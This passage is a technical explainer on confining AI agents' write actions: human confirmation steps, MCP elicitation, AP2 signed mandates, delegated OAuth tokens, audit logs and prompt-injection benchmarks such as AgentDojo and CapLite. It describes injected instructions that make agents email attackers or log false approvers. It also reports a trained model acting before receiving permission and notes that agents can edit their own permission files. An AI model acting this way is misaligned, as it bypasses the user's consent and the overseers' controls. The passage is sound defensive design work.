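The assistant then explains its recommendation and shows a preview of the low-level operations that the command would perform. The explanation might mention "a quick reset", while the preview would list the boards affected. The preview would be safer if the control software generated it from the procedure itself, because a model that is wrong about the command could describe it wrongly in both the explanation and the preview.

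Next, the shifter confirms the command in the control panel. The assistant can't do this, however sure it is of the diagnosis.

Finally, the service that runs commands checks the current state of the detector and its equipment. If it finds an unexpected beam condition or a conflicting alarm, it blocks the command and alerts the shifter. This check has to come last because the state may have changed while the shifter was reading.

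| Gate | A mistake it could stop | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's role | Someone without the right role starts a reset | An authorised shifter resets the wrong boards |
| Preview | The command covers more boards than the explanation mentions | The operations match a wrong diagnosis |
| Confirmation in the panel | The model tries to act on an instruction hidden in a log entry | The shifter confirms without reading |
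| Check of current state | The shifter starts a reset during an unexpected beam condition | The reset is allowed but useless |

This arrangement depends on the command service accepting commands only from the operator's panel. If the assistant held a credential for that service, it could issue commands without the operator pressing the button.

### The same procedure for Ana's address

The design works for ordinary software too. For Ana's change of address, it has five steps:

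1. The model proposes 14 Harbour Street. The proposal is only data, and the model's credential can't change the customer database.
2. The shop's application validates the proposal and displays it. It takes the customer number from Ana's login, checks that the shop delivers to the new address, and shows her the old address beside the new one. It also stores the version number of the record it has just read.
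3. Ana presses "Save" while logged in.
4. The server checks again that Ana may change this record, that the record is still the same version, and that the parcel hasn't left.
5. The server logs the result, including any refusal, with Ana as the acting user.

The fourth step can look redundant because the application checked nearly everything a moment earlier. But Ana might leave the page open and go to lunch. Meanwhile her partner, who shares the account, changes the address to 22 Station Road on the shop's website, and the record goes from version 7 to version 8. When Ana comes back and presses "Save", the server runs this:

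```sql
UPDATE customers
SET address = '14 Harbour Street', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'C-1042' AND version = 7;
```

No record matches, so the database changes nothing. The application shows Ana that the address is now 22 Station Road and lets her choose whether to replace it. The check and the change belong in one statement because her partner's edit could arrive between them if the server ran them separately.

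The version number protects only the customer record. If the shop keeps dispatches in another table, the server has to check that table in the same transaction. A control room can't get quite the same guarantee, since the state of the beam can change just after the software has checked it. ALICE relies on automatic interlocks to deal with most faults, and they would have to protect against these late changes as well.

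Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, build similar checks into a gateway between an agent and an application. The gateway can hold a write as a draft for review. It previews the write's effects and ties the preview to the exact contents of the call with a hash, a short code that changes if the contents change. If someone approves deleting record 123 and the agent then submits record 124, the hash no longer matches. An optional second check catches records that have changed since the preview.

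Zhu and Wang also consider users who approve an action before they know exactly what it will affect. A user might ask an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete "the one I approve". Their design authorises only the search at first, and authorises a deletion once the user has picked a record and confirmed. Similarly, if Ana asks the assistant to use "the address in my last email", she has not yet approved any particular address.

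### A typed "yes" and a button press

The shop could skip the button and have the assistant ask, "Shall I change it to 14 Harbour Street?" Ana types "yes". Her answer becomes more text in the conversation, which the model interprets before calling `update_delivery_address`. If she typed "yes, but only for this parcel", the model might still change her permanent address. The server receives no evidence that Ana agreed, because the call would look the same if the model had never waited for her answer.

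Training can make a model less likely to wait for a user's reply before acting. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simulated household tasks, in which an agent finds things out by acting. They then tested it on customer-service conversations, in which it also has to ask. When the trained model wrote a request to the user, it made a tool call in the same turn 94.3% of the time. In 55.8% of its conversations, up from 0.5% before the training, it made at least one call that depended on information or permission it had requested but not yet received. In one conversation, the model asked for the customer's user ID and immediately looked up an example ID from the tool's description.

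The 55.8% comes from a small model with narrow training, and it counts missing permission and missing information together. When the researchers added customer-service tasks to the training, they no longer found violations of this kind, so a good commercial assistant should do far better. But training on household tasks, which are unrelated to customer service, was enough to break the habit. A builder who relies on typed consent would need to retest it whenever the model changes.

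When the user clicks a button, the click goes to the application, which has a record of who is logged in and which proposal was on the screen. The model doesn't interpret anything. Typing can work equally well if the application handles it. For example, Ana could type the new postcode into a confirmation box, and the application could check it without the model.

The button stops being a safeguard if the assistant can click it. If ChatGPT's agent mode were controlling Ana's browser while she was logged in to the shop, it could press "Save", and the shop's log would show that Ana had pressed it. The shop would need a step that the assistant couldn't complete, such as a confirmation on Ana's phone.

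### Meta Chat: propose, confirm and revert

*The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) describes Meta Chat, a prototype from November 2026 that also lets users undo a change. Meta Chat is an assistant inside a chat program called Chat AI and has no connection with the company Meta. It helps people use the program by finding old conversations, explaining settings and proposing changes to them.

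In one example, a user asks about the settings of a conversation called "LLM Evaluation". The assistant reports which model the conversation uses and proposes a different one. The program validates the proposal's fixed fields, then shows a card with the conversation's name, the old and new values where it has them, and a button to accept the changes. Only the program can apply the changes, and only after the user clicks the button. Kunkel and Doosthosseini want ordinary code, not the prompt, to reject a conversation that doesn't exist or a change that nobody confirmed.

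The user can revert a change only while the setting still has the value that the change gave it. If the user accepts the new model and later picks a third one by hand, the program won't revert to the first, since that would overwrite the user's own choice. This is much like the version check on Ana's record.

Undoing a change restores the data but doesn't always reverse the effects of the change. If Ana's parcel had already left for Harbour Street, the shop could put 8 Mill Lane back in her record, but the parcel would still go to Harbour Street. Reverting suits Meta Chat because most of its changes are to settings and to the names and locations of conversations.

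Meta Chat treats personas, which are ready-made instructions and settings for a new chat, even more cautiously. The assistant sees persona descriptions and can offer a link to one. When the user clicks, the program fetches the persona and starts a separate chat. The original assistant never reads the persona's instructions, which a stranger may have written, so they can't influence it.

The prototype has no lasting audit log yet, and Kunkel and Doosthosseini haven't tested it in a user study. It shows that the cycle can work in a real program, but not that people use it carefully.

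### Email drafts

Email programs have offered a simple version of this arrangement for years. An assistant writes a message and saves it as a draft, and the user reads it and presses "Send".

Saving a draft is a write operation because it adds something to the mailbox, so an assistant that drafts is not strictly read-only. But nobody outside the mailbox receives the draft until the user sends it, so mistakes in it are easy to correct. The separation between drafting and sending is firmest if the mail provider also requires a different permission for each, so that the assistant's credential can't send anything.

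Drafts are easy to review in that the user sees the whole message in a familiar window. But people tend to check the text more carefully than the recipients, so they could miss an outsider whom a misled model added to the CC line. Email programs also don't usually have an equivalent of the fourth step in Ana's case. If the assistant drafts an acceptance on Monday and the other side withdraws the offer on Tuesday, pressing "Send" on Wednesday will still send the acceptance.

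### Keeping the last step outside the model in MCP

A developer who offers tools through MCP can also leave the final step to the user. The server can pause a tool call to request input from the user, such as a confirmation. In the July version of the standard, the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The request can use form mode or URL mode. In form mode, the client collects the answer and passes it to the server, which has to trust that the client showed the form to a person. In URL mode, the server gives the client a URL where the user completes the step. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires clients to show the full URL, get the user's consent before opening it, and open it in a way that prevents the client and the model from seeing the page or what the user enters. URL mode is mainly for passwords, payments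 and permission to use other services, but it would suit Ana's address too.

The model would call a tool to begin the change. The shop's server would store the proposed address and return a link to a confirmation page. Ana would open the page, log in if necessary, compare the addresses and press "Save". The standard bars personal information from the link, so it would carry only a reference to the stored proposal and not her new address. The link also mustn't log in whoever opens it.

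When Ana agrees to open the link, the client returns `accept`. She might then close the page without saving, so the server has to check whether she saved the change before it tells the model that the address has changed.

The server must also verify that the user logged in on the page is the user who started the request. In the standard's example, Alice starts connecting an outside account and sends her link to Bob, who approves because he thinks he is connecting his own account. Without this check, the server would attach Bob's account to Alice's session, and she could use it. Meta's assistant did damage by skipping a similar check.

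The other method keeps everything in the chat window. In January 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) launched MCP Apps, which let a tool display a form, dashboard or other interface inside the conversation. A developer can mark a tool as available only to that interface. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* includes a shopping cart with a tool for changing quantities:

```text
name:        update-quantity
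arguments:   itemId, quantity
visibility:  ["app"]
```

With this setting, the user can change the number of items in the cart, but the model doesn't see the tool. Model Context Protocol suggests such tools for buttons and forms. The developer has to choose this setting, because by default both the model and the interface can call a tool.

This barrier is weaker than it looks because the server still lists the tool, and Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* leaves the client to hide the tool from the model. As with any hidden tool, the server will still run it for a caller with the right credential.

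A call from the interface also doesn't prove that anyone clicked a button. In another example from the same guide, a dashboard calls an interface-only tool every two seconds to refresh its data. Code that can do this could also call `update-quantity` while the user is reading something else. Clients can require approval for calls that come from an interface, and they show these interfaces in a sandbox that limits what the code can reach. But the connector's developer designs the buttons, and OpenAI warns that a misleading interface could encourage users to do something unsafe.

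Interface-only tools are fine for a shopping cart, where the buyer sees the quantities again before paying. URL mode is better for a change of address or a payment because the server can identify the person itself instead of relying on the client to hide a tool.

### When the person approves the wrong thing

None of these designs helps much if the person accepts a wrong proposal. Many people approve an assistant's requests without much attention, and pressing a button outside the chat can become as automatic as clicking an approval card inside it.

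Zhu and Wang's results show how much a gateway can leave for the reviewer to catch. In 306 trials, models worked on invented tasks through their gateway and completed no unsafe action. But the gateway accepted unsafe proposals at rates of about 9% to 27%, all as drafts that never ran. In real use, somebody would have to recognise those drafts as unsafe. Stricter rules eliminated them but made the system much less useful. Zhu and Wang also warn that an attacker could exhaust reviewers with large numbers of plausible drafts, and they recommend limiting how many an agent can create.

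People can review a proposal better when they already know the relevant facts. Ana knows where she lives, so she will probably notice if the assistant writes 41 Harbour Street. A shifter who asks the assistant which boards have failed doesn't know the answer, and the preview shows what a reset will do but not whether those boards are the problem. To judge that, the shifter needs to see the readings and alarms behind the diagnosis, preferably in the ordinary control panels and not only in the assistant's summary.

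The assistant could also make this harder over time. Kunkel and Doosthosseini worry that people who do everything through a chat will stop learning the rest of the program and trust the answers too much. A shifter who has accepted a hundred correct diagnoses may struggle to notice the first wrong one.

Mermer and colleagues plan to have operators rate suggestions as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and to measure time to diagnosis, number of manual interventions, and operators' workload and trust. They don't plan to measure how often operators confirm a wrong command. They could measure this in the laboratory by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many the operators accept. That count would matter more than trust scores, which could rise while operators were checking less.

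The CERN design still limits the harm from a bad approval. A shifter who trusts a wrong diagnosis can start only an approved procedure, within its limits and while the equipment is in a suitable state. That could waste time or interrupt data collection, but it is far less dangerous than letting the shifter approve any command the model writes.

### Actions without a button

The same limits mean that Quick Commands can't deal with a fault that nobody foresaw. Experts have to define, approve and test each procedure, so they will presumably start with common problems. A shifter most needs help with unusual faults, and for those the assistant could only offer advice.

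This is a limited loss in a control room, because the shifters would keep their existing controls and ALICE already leaves non-standard situations to people. If a fault has no Quick Command, the assistant could find the relevant procedure and suggest calling an expert.

Office software needs a wider variety of actions, but a button doesn't have to fix every detail in advance. For example, a shop can use one form for every address it delivers to. Meta Chat can put several changes on one card, or apply a setting to every conversation. Its users still have to delete or export conversations by hand, because the prototype doesn't support proposals for those actions yet.

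Developers could fill such gaps with a general button that runs whatever command the model writes. This would cover almost everything, but the server could no longer check the command against a known procedure, and few users could judge it. A general tool that needs no button is worse. Kunkel and Doosthosseini point out that some agents keep their own settings in ordinary files, so an agent with a file-editing tool can change its permissions without showing the confirmation card.

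## Agent payments: recording which person authorised an action

When Ana presses "Save" on the shop's page, the shop logs the change under her name, and no other company has to rely on that log. In a purchase, the seller, the company that stores the buyer's card and the card network all want evidence that the buyer agreed, and none of them can see the buyer's screen. If an AI agent places the order, they also need to know what the buyer allowed it to do.

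Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard, on 16 September 2025 to deal with this. AP2 lets a person sign a purchase, or a set of limits on a future purchase, in a form that the other companies can check. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and treats every model and agent as a potential attacker.

### What the buyer signs

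A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key secret and signs with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with the secret key and that nobody has changed the signed contents since.

AP2 calls the signed documents mandates, and each purchase has two. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

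The documentation uses the example of a pair of gold trainers that cost $199. Suppose Ana asks her shopping agent to buy them and keeps her phone in her hand:

1. The agent puts the trainers in a cart. The merchant sends back a signed checkout with the item, the price and the return policy.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, which links them to this purchase and to each other.
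3. The agent passes the drafts to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that all the parties trust. It shows Ana the purchase, confirms her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to Ana's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks the mandate and charges the card through its payment processor.
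6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The Trusted Surface could be part of Ana's phone or browser, her bank's app, or a separate part of the shopping app. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the April 2026 version of the specification, requires it to be ordinary software, with no language model handling its messages or doing any of its processing. As in the CERN design, the person commits the model's proposed action somewhere the model can't reach.

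AP2 allows two signing arrangements, and only one uses the buyer's own key. In that one, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives Ana a digital credential, and the Trusted Surface signs with her key. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after its app has asked her, so the merchant has only that company's word that Ana agreed. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but every merchant has to decide which agent companies to believe, and each company has to keep its key away from its own agent. The documentation's sample mandates for the gold trainers use the second arrangement, with a key labelled `agent-provider-key-1`.

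### What the other companies can check

| Company | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate | The signature, and that the hash matches the latest checkout it created |
| Credential provider, and sometimes the card network | Payment Mandate | The signature, and any limits on amount, payee or card |
| Merchant's payment processor | Payment token | That the token is for this checkout |

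If the merchant raises the price after Ana has approved $199, the hash of the new checkout won't match the one in her mandate, and the merchant has to refuse the order. For the same reason, a thief who steals her Payment Mandate can't use it for a different checkout. Companies may use AI agents for other parts of the job, but these checks have to run in ordinary code.

The split into two mandates also protects Ana's privacy. The payment companies don't need to know what she bought, and her agent doesn't need to see her full card details. If she later disputes the purchase, an investigator can use the hash to link the two mandates.

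AP2 matters more when the buyer is absent. When the buyer is present, it is often more complex than the purchase requires. According to the specification, an ordinary checkout page could often do the same job, since the buyer sees and approves the final order either way.

### Buying while the user is away

Ana may want trainers that aren't on sale yet. She can sign the mandates in advance with limits in place of a final order, which AP2 calls leaving them open. With the values from the documentation's example, she would approve this:

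```text
Item:       SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's size 9
Quantity:   1
Merchant:   Demo Merchant
Amount:     $200 at most
Valid for:  one hour
```

The open mandates also contain the public key of Ana's agent. When the trainers appear, the agent fills in closed mandates for the order and signs them with the matching private key. The merchant and the credential provider each receive Ana's limits and the agent's order, and check the order against the limits. If either company doesn't recognise one of the limits, it must treat the check as failed, and it can ask Ana to approve the order herself.

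An earlier version of AP2 had a Cart Mandate for buyers who were present and an Intent Mandate for those who weren't, and older articles still use those names. Version 0.2 replaced them with open and closed versions of the same two documents.

This gives the agent narrow write access. The limits resemble the rules that ChatGPT administrators can place on a tool's arguments, but the seller and the wallet enforce them, so they hold even if someone takes over the assistant completely. A hidden instruction on a web page could still make the agent choose badly, but it could not make the agent spend $900 or pay a stranger.

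The protection is only as good as the limits, and some preferences are hard to express as limits. The documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A wallet can check the price, but the agent has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of acceptable ticket codes, for the user to approve, before a merchant can check it.

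Version 0.2 also provides weak protection against repeat purchases. A shopping agent must not use the same open mandate for a second order unless it has a signed receipt rejecting the first. This rule relies on the agent to comply, but under AP2 the other parties are not supposed to trust the agent. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping orders but don't have to. Given AP2's warnings about the agent, a wallet should reject them anyway.

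AP2 defines the spending limit as a whole number of cents, so $200 is `20000`, but one example in the documentation gives a limit of `100.50`, which looks like dollars. A company that read `20000` as dollars would let the agent spend up to $20,000 instead of $200.

### Adoption in 2026

Companies' support for AP2 is easier to document than its use. On 28 April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced version 0.2, which supports payments made while the user is absent. Neither Google nor the alliance gave a figure for live purchases made through AP2.

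AP2 is an optional extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that merchants use to sell through Google's AI Mode and Gemini. In the version of UCP dated 25 August, AP2 is active only if the merchant and the platform both declare support for it. Google tells merchants to use UCP for ordinary checkout inside its AI products, and to add AP2 if they plan to let agents buy in the user's absence. A sale through Gemini therefore doesn't show that anyone signed a mandate. AP2's sample programs use mock payment providers.

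AP2 is one of several existing or proposed standards for agents. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has proposed "Intent Services" that would let payment companies register and look up what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports on an effort to make the rival payment protocols work together. Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are writing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses in general (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). PYMNTS expects several of these standards to survive, each handling a different layer of a purchase (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026).

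Consumers may be slower than the companies to adopt agent payments. PYMNTS found that 56% would let an agent search for and compare products (roughly, read-only access), while 37% would let it authorise a payment (write access).

### Whose name goes on a change

Most writes don't involve a card network, but the question of who did it still comes up after any mistake. Suppose Alice works in customer support at Ana's shop, and her assistant changes the delivery address on Ana's record. The assistant can access the database under three kinds of identity.

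| Identity | What the history shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | `support-bot` changed the address | Which employee asked for the change |
| Alice's own account | `alice` changed the address | That an assistant made the call |
| Delegated identity | `alice`, through `support-assistant` | Whether she approved this particular change |

With Alice's own account, as with Copilot's connectors, the assistant is limited to her permissions. But its request arrives with a token that the server issued for Alice. The server looks up the token, finds her name and writes this in the history:

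```text
14:06:31   alice   delivery address changed
```

The line would be the same if Alice had typed the address into a form herself. If forty addresses are wrong, the shop can't tell whether Alice was careless or her assistant misread forty emails. She can't clear herself, and a dishonest employee could blame an assistant that had done nothing.

Often the server receives information about which application made a request but doesn't record it. An OAuth token is normally tied to a particular application as well as to a person, so the shop could log both. That information is missing when the assistant uses Alice's password or a browser where she has already logged in.

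### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

OAuth has had a remedy since January 2020, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The RFC separates impersonation, in which software is indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, in which the software acts for the user but keeps its own identity.

To get delegation, the assistant's application sends the shop's login server two tokens, one representing Alice and one representing the assistant. If the server's rules allow this assistant to act for her, it returns a new token with contents like these:

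```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "sub": "alice@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" },
  "scope": "address:update",
  "exp": 1796220600
}
```

The `sub` (subject) field names the user, and the `act` (actor) field names the software using the token. The token works only at the order system, covers only address changes, and expires at 14:10 on 2 December 2026. Because the order system receives both names, it can log them and give the assistant fewer rights than Alice has. For example, it might let Alice issue refunds by hand but refuse the same request when `act` is present.

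If the assistant hands part of the work to another agent, the new token can record the chain by nesting one `act` field inside another. When the server decides whether to allow a call, the only agent it considers is the outermost one, which is making the call; the earlier agents are listed only as a record.

Applications have to choose delegation, because the second token is optional and an application that sends only Alice's will usually get back a token that names only her. A token with both names is much less specific than an AP2 mandate. Until it expires, the assistant can use it to change any address that Alice could, and nothing in it shows that she agreed to 14 Harbour Street.

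Standards bodies are trying to combine the two ideas. In the April announcement, the FIDO Alliance (2026) set up a working group on how people delegate actions to agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. One of its tasks is to clearly distinguish actions started by a user from those started by an agent, a distinction missing from Alice's history. A separate group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is turning AP2 and a related Mastercard framework called Verifiable Intent into payment specifications.

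This work was still at an early stage in the documents that AP2 and the alliance published in 2026. The alliance had started the groups but had not finished a specification. AP2's method for chaining an agent's signature to a user's depends on a document that its reference list calls an "Individual Draft", meaning one author's proposal. A shop that wants delegated identity for its own software can use token exchange today, but it will probably have to rebuild anything that depends on the newer formats.

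### Why the model must not supply the user's name

A developer could try to get the same log by adding an argument to the tool:

```text
update_delivery_address(acting_user, customer_id, new_address)
```

If `acting_user` is a tool argument, the model fills it in from the conversation, including any email it has read, so the history could look informative but name the wrong person. If a stranger's message claims to come from Priya, the support manager, the model might enter her name. The server would then log the change as Priya's even though she was on holiday, and might also apply her permissions.

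The server should take the name of the person who authorised the action from the login or the token, as it does with Ana's customer number when she uses the shop herself. The tool should not have an input for the name.

*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses this design in a test environment for studying how agents handle private data. Its agents use real email, chat and calendar software running in sealed containers. The tool for sending email has separate inputs for the recipient and the body but none for the sender. The server sets the sender, so an agent can't send an email as somebody else.

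The same applies to every field used as evidence. If the model can set `approved_by`, the approvals in the log don't prove that a person authorised the actions.

### A log record for one change

Suppose the shop has moved to the propose-and-commit arrangement. An email asks support to send Ana's parcels to 14 Harbour Street, the assistant drafts the change, and Alice presses "Save" in the order system. A useful record would look like this:

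```json
{
  "acting_user":     "alice@shop.example",
  "proposed_by":     "support-assistant",
  "proposal_source": "email M-5531",
  "approval_method": "Save button, passkey login",
  "operation":       "update_delivery_address",
  "parameters": {
    "customer_id":   "C-1042",
    "old_address":   "8 Mill Lane",
    "new_address":   "14 Harbour Street"
  },
  "shown_at":        "2026-12-02T14:06:27Z",
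  "approved_at":     "2026-12-02T14:06:29Z",
  "result":          "saved"
}
```

The shop's server writes the whole log entry, taking Alice's name from her login and the assistant's name from the stored proposal. It must record the parameter values the database received, because the assistant's summary could be wrong. The server should also log refusals, because a run of them from one email may be the first sign of an attack.

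The assistant must not be able to edit the log. If outsiders will have to rely on the log, the shop should not be the only party able to vouch for it, since whoever runs the database can usually change old entries. In AP2, the merchant and the payment processor sign receipts and the buyer's side signs the mandates, so no single company can change the record unnoticed. Payments justify the extra work. For address changes, a log that staff can add to but not alter is probably enough.

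### What a record can't prove

If the log is intact, this record proves that someone signed in as Alice pressed "Save" on these exact values at 14:06, and that the assistant had drafted them. The passkey makes it likely that the person was Alice, though she may have left her computer unlocked.

It doesn't prove that she read the page. She had it open for two seconds, which suggests she didn't read much, but a longer time wouldn't show that she had understood it.

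The record also doesn't prove that the change was right. The email could have come from a thief who wanted Ana's parcel. Alice would then have approved a fraudulent change in good faith, and every field in the record would still be accurate. Sharma and Grossman accept the same limit for their permission system, which can guarantee that an action was allowed but not that it was correct. The `proposal_source` field helps because it leads an investigator to the email, while a record with only Alice's name would lead only to her.

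Some of the language used for agent payments implies more than this. The AP2 documentation uses the phrase "non-repudiable proof of intent", and Mastercard's framework has "intent" in its name. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the evidence more exactly as showing what the user approved. For their own gateway, Zhu and Wang define intent as the request the user expressed, because software can't observe what somebody had in mind.

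A signed mandate shows what the user approved only if the confirmation screen matched it. In one AP2 example, the purchase of a pet rabbit for $150, the agent's request contains the screen text and the mandate as separate objects, which agree. If a misled agent wrote "$150" in the screen text and a larger sum in the mandate, the buyer's protection would depend on the Trusted Surface comparing the two or, better, building the screen from the mandate.

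The difference between approval and consent will matter most in disputes. AP2 supplies evidence and leaves the card networks to decide who bears the loss. Signed mandates should help a buyer whose agent broke her limits, because anyone can compare the order with what she signed. They could hurt a buyer whose agent was misled by a fake review and recommended worthless trainers at $199, because the merchant can prove that she approved the purchase with her fingerprint. If the card network treated her signature as conclusive, she would bear the loss even though she had been deceived.

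## Experiments that let an agent read freely and restrict its writes

A signed mandate or a good log helps people judge a write after it has happened. Several research groups have instead tried to stop bad writes before they happen, while letting the agent read almost anything. They have measured how many attacks this stops and how many ordinary tasks it disrupts.

### AgentDojo

Most of these measurements come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated apps for an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 tasks that a user might give an agent and a separate list of goals that an attacker might have. Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker goal. For example, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while the data contains a planted instruction to email a security code to the attacker.

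After each run, code checks the agent's answer and the contents of the apps. Debenedetti and colleagues report the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly during an attack, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Readers need the first two figures to judge the third, because injected instructions can't succeed against an agent that does nothing.

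The first version of AgentDojo had 629 test cases. Version 1.2.2 has 949, partly because it added new attacks on the office suite from *agentdojo inspect*, a modified version of AgentDojo.

In one of the simplest and most effective defences in the original AgentDojo paper, the model chose the tools it would need before reading any data and could then use only those. This filter cut the attack success rate from nearly half for an undefended GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked because many tasks required only reading, such as summarising emails, while the attacker needed a write, such as sending one. The filter can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the test cases. An attacker might also tell the agent to wait until a later task requires the right tool. AgentDojo doesn't test this because it gives the agent only one task at a time.

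### Letting lookups skip the audit

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, November 2026) tested a stricter version of this idea. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes a plan. The plan lists the tools the task needs, any order they must follow, and any arguments the request determines, such as a named recipient. Ordinary code then compares each of the agent's calls with the plan. It blocks calls that are outside the plan or out of order, and flags calls with unexpected arguments for review.

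In one AgentDojo task, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event, and for a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes an instruction to email an attacker, and the undefended agent obeyed it. The audit blocks the email because `send_email` isn't in the plan, and the injected text can't add it because the plan was finished before the agent read the event.

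The audit also interrupted legitimate work by flagging something in 40% of the tasks that nobody had attacked, often because the plan had left out a harmless lookup. Shavit therefore read the descriptions of AgentDojo's 69 distinct tools and sorted them by hand. 44 were local reads, which look up the user's own mail, calendar, files, chats, bookings or bank data. Another 24 were writes or outward actions. The last, `get_webpage`, was an external read.

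Local reads could now skip the audit. If an attacker tricks the agent into searching the inbox, the search does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, which the audit still checks. Shavit kept `get_webpage` under the audit because a web address can carry private data out, as in ShadowLeak.

| Audit | Attacks that reached a harmful step | Ordinary tasks flagged or blocked | Ordinary tasks blocked |
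|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Full audit of every call | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Full audit, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
| Full audit, local reads and `get_webpage` exempt | 5.8% | 26.8% | 17.5% |
| No check on order, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

Exempting local reads made the audit less disruptive without letting any more attacks through. Exempting the web fetch as well nearly tripled the number of attacks that got through. Shavit preferred the last arrangement in the table, which keeps the list of tools and the checks on arguments but drops the rules about order. It spoils far fewer tasks but is slightly less secure.

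The result depends on what counts as a successful attack. Many attacks begin with a lookup, so if the audit has to catch an attack's first call, the exemption raises the full audit's failures from 3.3% to 11.4%. Shavit began measuring at the harmful step only after noticing this, but reports both figures. Measuring at the harmful step makes sense as long as local reads are harmless.

A second model, called the "guardian", can reduce interruptions further by reviewing flagged calls. It receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but none of the text the agent has read. With Shavit's preferred arrangement and one set of plans, the guardian reduced the share of ordinary tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%. It released none of 226 harmful calls and took about 3.6 seconds per decision.

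Shavit produced these security figures by replaying logs of old runs by a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Shavit assumed that an agent gives up after the audit stops a call, although a real agent might find another route. Shavit also counted every blocked task as a failure, although a real agent might finish some of them another way. Researchers had run AgentDojo's simple tool filter live on the same tasks, and it let through 6.5% of attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed, so Shavit doesn't claim to have beaten it.

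Shavit also ran a live test with the newer GPT-5.2. The planted instructions reached the model in all 20 runs, but it never followed them, so the audit had nothing to stop. The 45.7% therefore describes an older agent that was easily misled by planted instructions. But 20 runs with a well-known attack don't show that newer models are safe.

### CapLite: committing to writes before reading

In Shavit's design, a language model writes the plan, so a bad plan can permit an attack. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) tested how often this happens when an agent's own small model writes the rules. It used 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of them small enough (1.7 to 12 billion parameters) to run on a user's own device.

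The first experiments tested four existing defences. Progent has the model write a policy on permitted calls, IPIGuard has it plan a graph of calls, and DRIFT has it write a sequence of steps and a checklist of arguments. CaMeL has the model write a program, which an interpreter runs while tracking where each value came from. The models' mistakes let attacks through Progent on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard on 13 and DRIFT on 11. CaMeL was much more secure, but one model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose with model size from 3.0% to 14.2%, because the larger models followed injected instructions more often and their policies didn't make up for it.

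CapLite doesn't let the model write the rules. It divides a task as follows:

1. The planner, which sees only the user's request and the tool documentation, lists up to ten calls. It can leave placeholders for values that the agent still has to look up. The writes on this list are final, so nothing can add to them or reorder them later.
2. The reader makes up to ten lookups and can change course as it learns more.
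3. A binder fills each placeholder by choosing from values that ordinary code has extracted, while a composer writes free text such as the body of an email.
4. The mediator, which is ordinary code, checks each committed write and runs it if it passes.
5. A reporter writes the answer to the user.

Under the mediator's main rule, each argument that decides whom or what a write affects must exactly match something in the user's request, or the user must confirm it. These arguments include recipients, accounts, amounts, channels and record numbers. The mediator also checks the reader's calls and blocks any web address that the user didn't give.

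Xu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee write integrity. Text planted by an attacker can't add a write, or change a write's recipient, amount or object to one the user didn't state or confirm. This holds even if the model treats everything the attacker wrote as true. The guarantee doesn't cover dates, free text or the final answer, so an injection could still put a meeting on the wrong day or add a phishing link to an email the user asked for.

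It is essential that the agent commit to its writes before it reads. When Xu and colleagues let the planner add writes after reading, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, and 106 did when they removed the mediator instead. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a related result about agents that can lock a dangerous tool, which is that security is guaranteed only if the agent locks the tool before its first untrusted read.

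#### A request CapLite can finish, and one it can't

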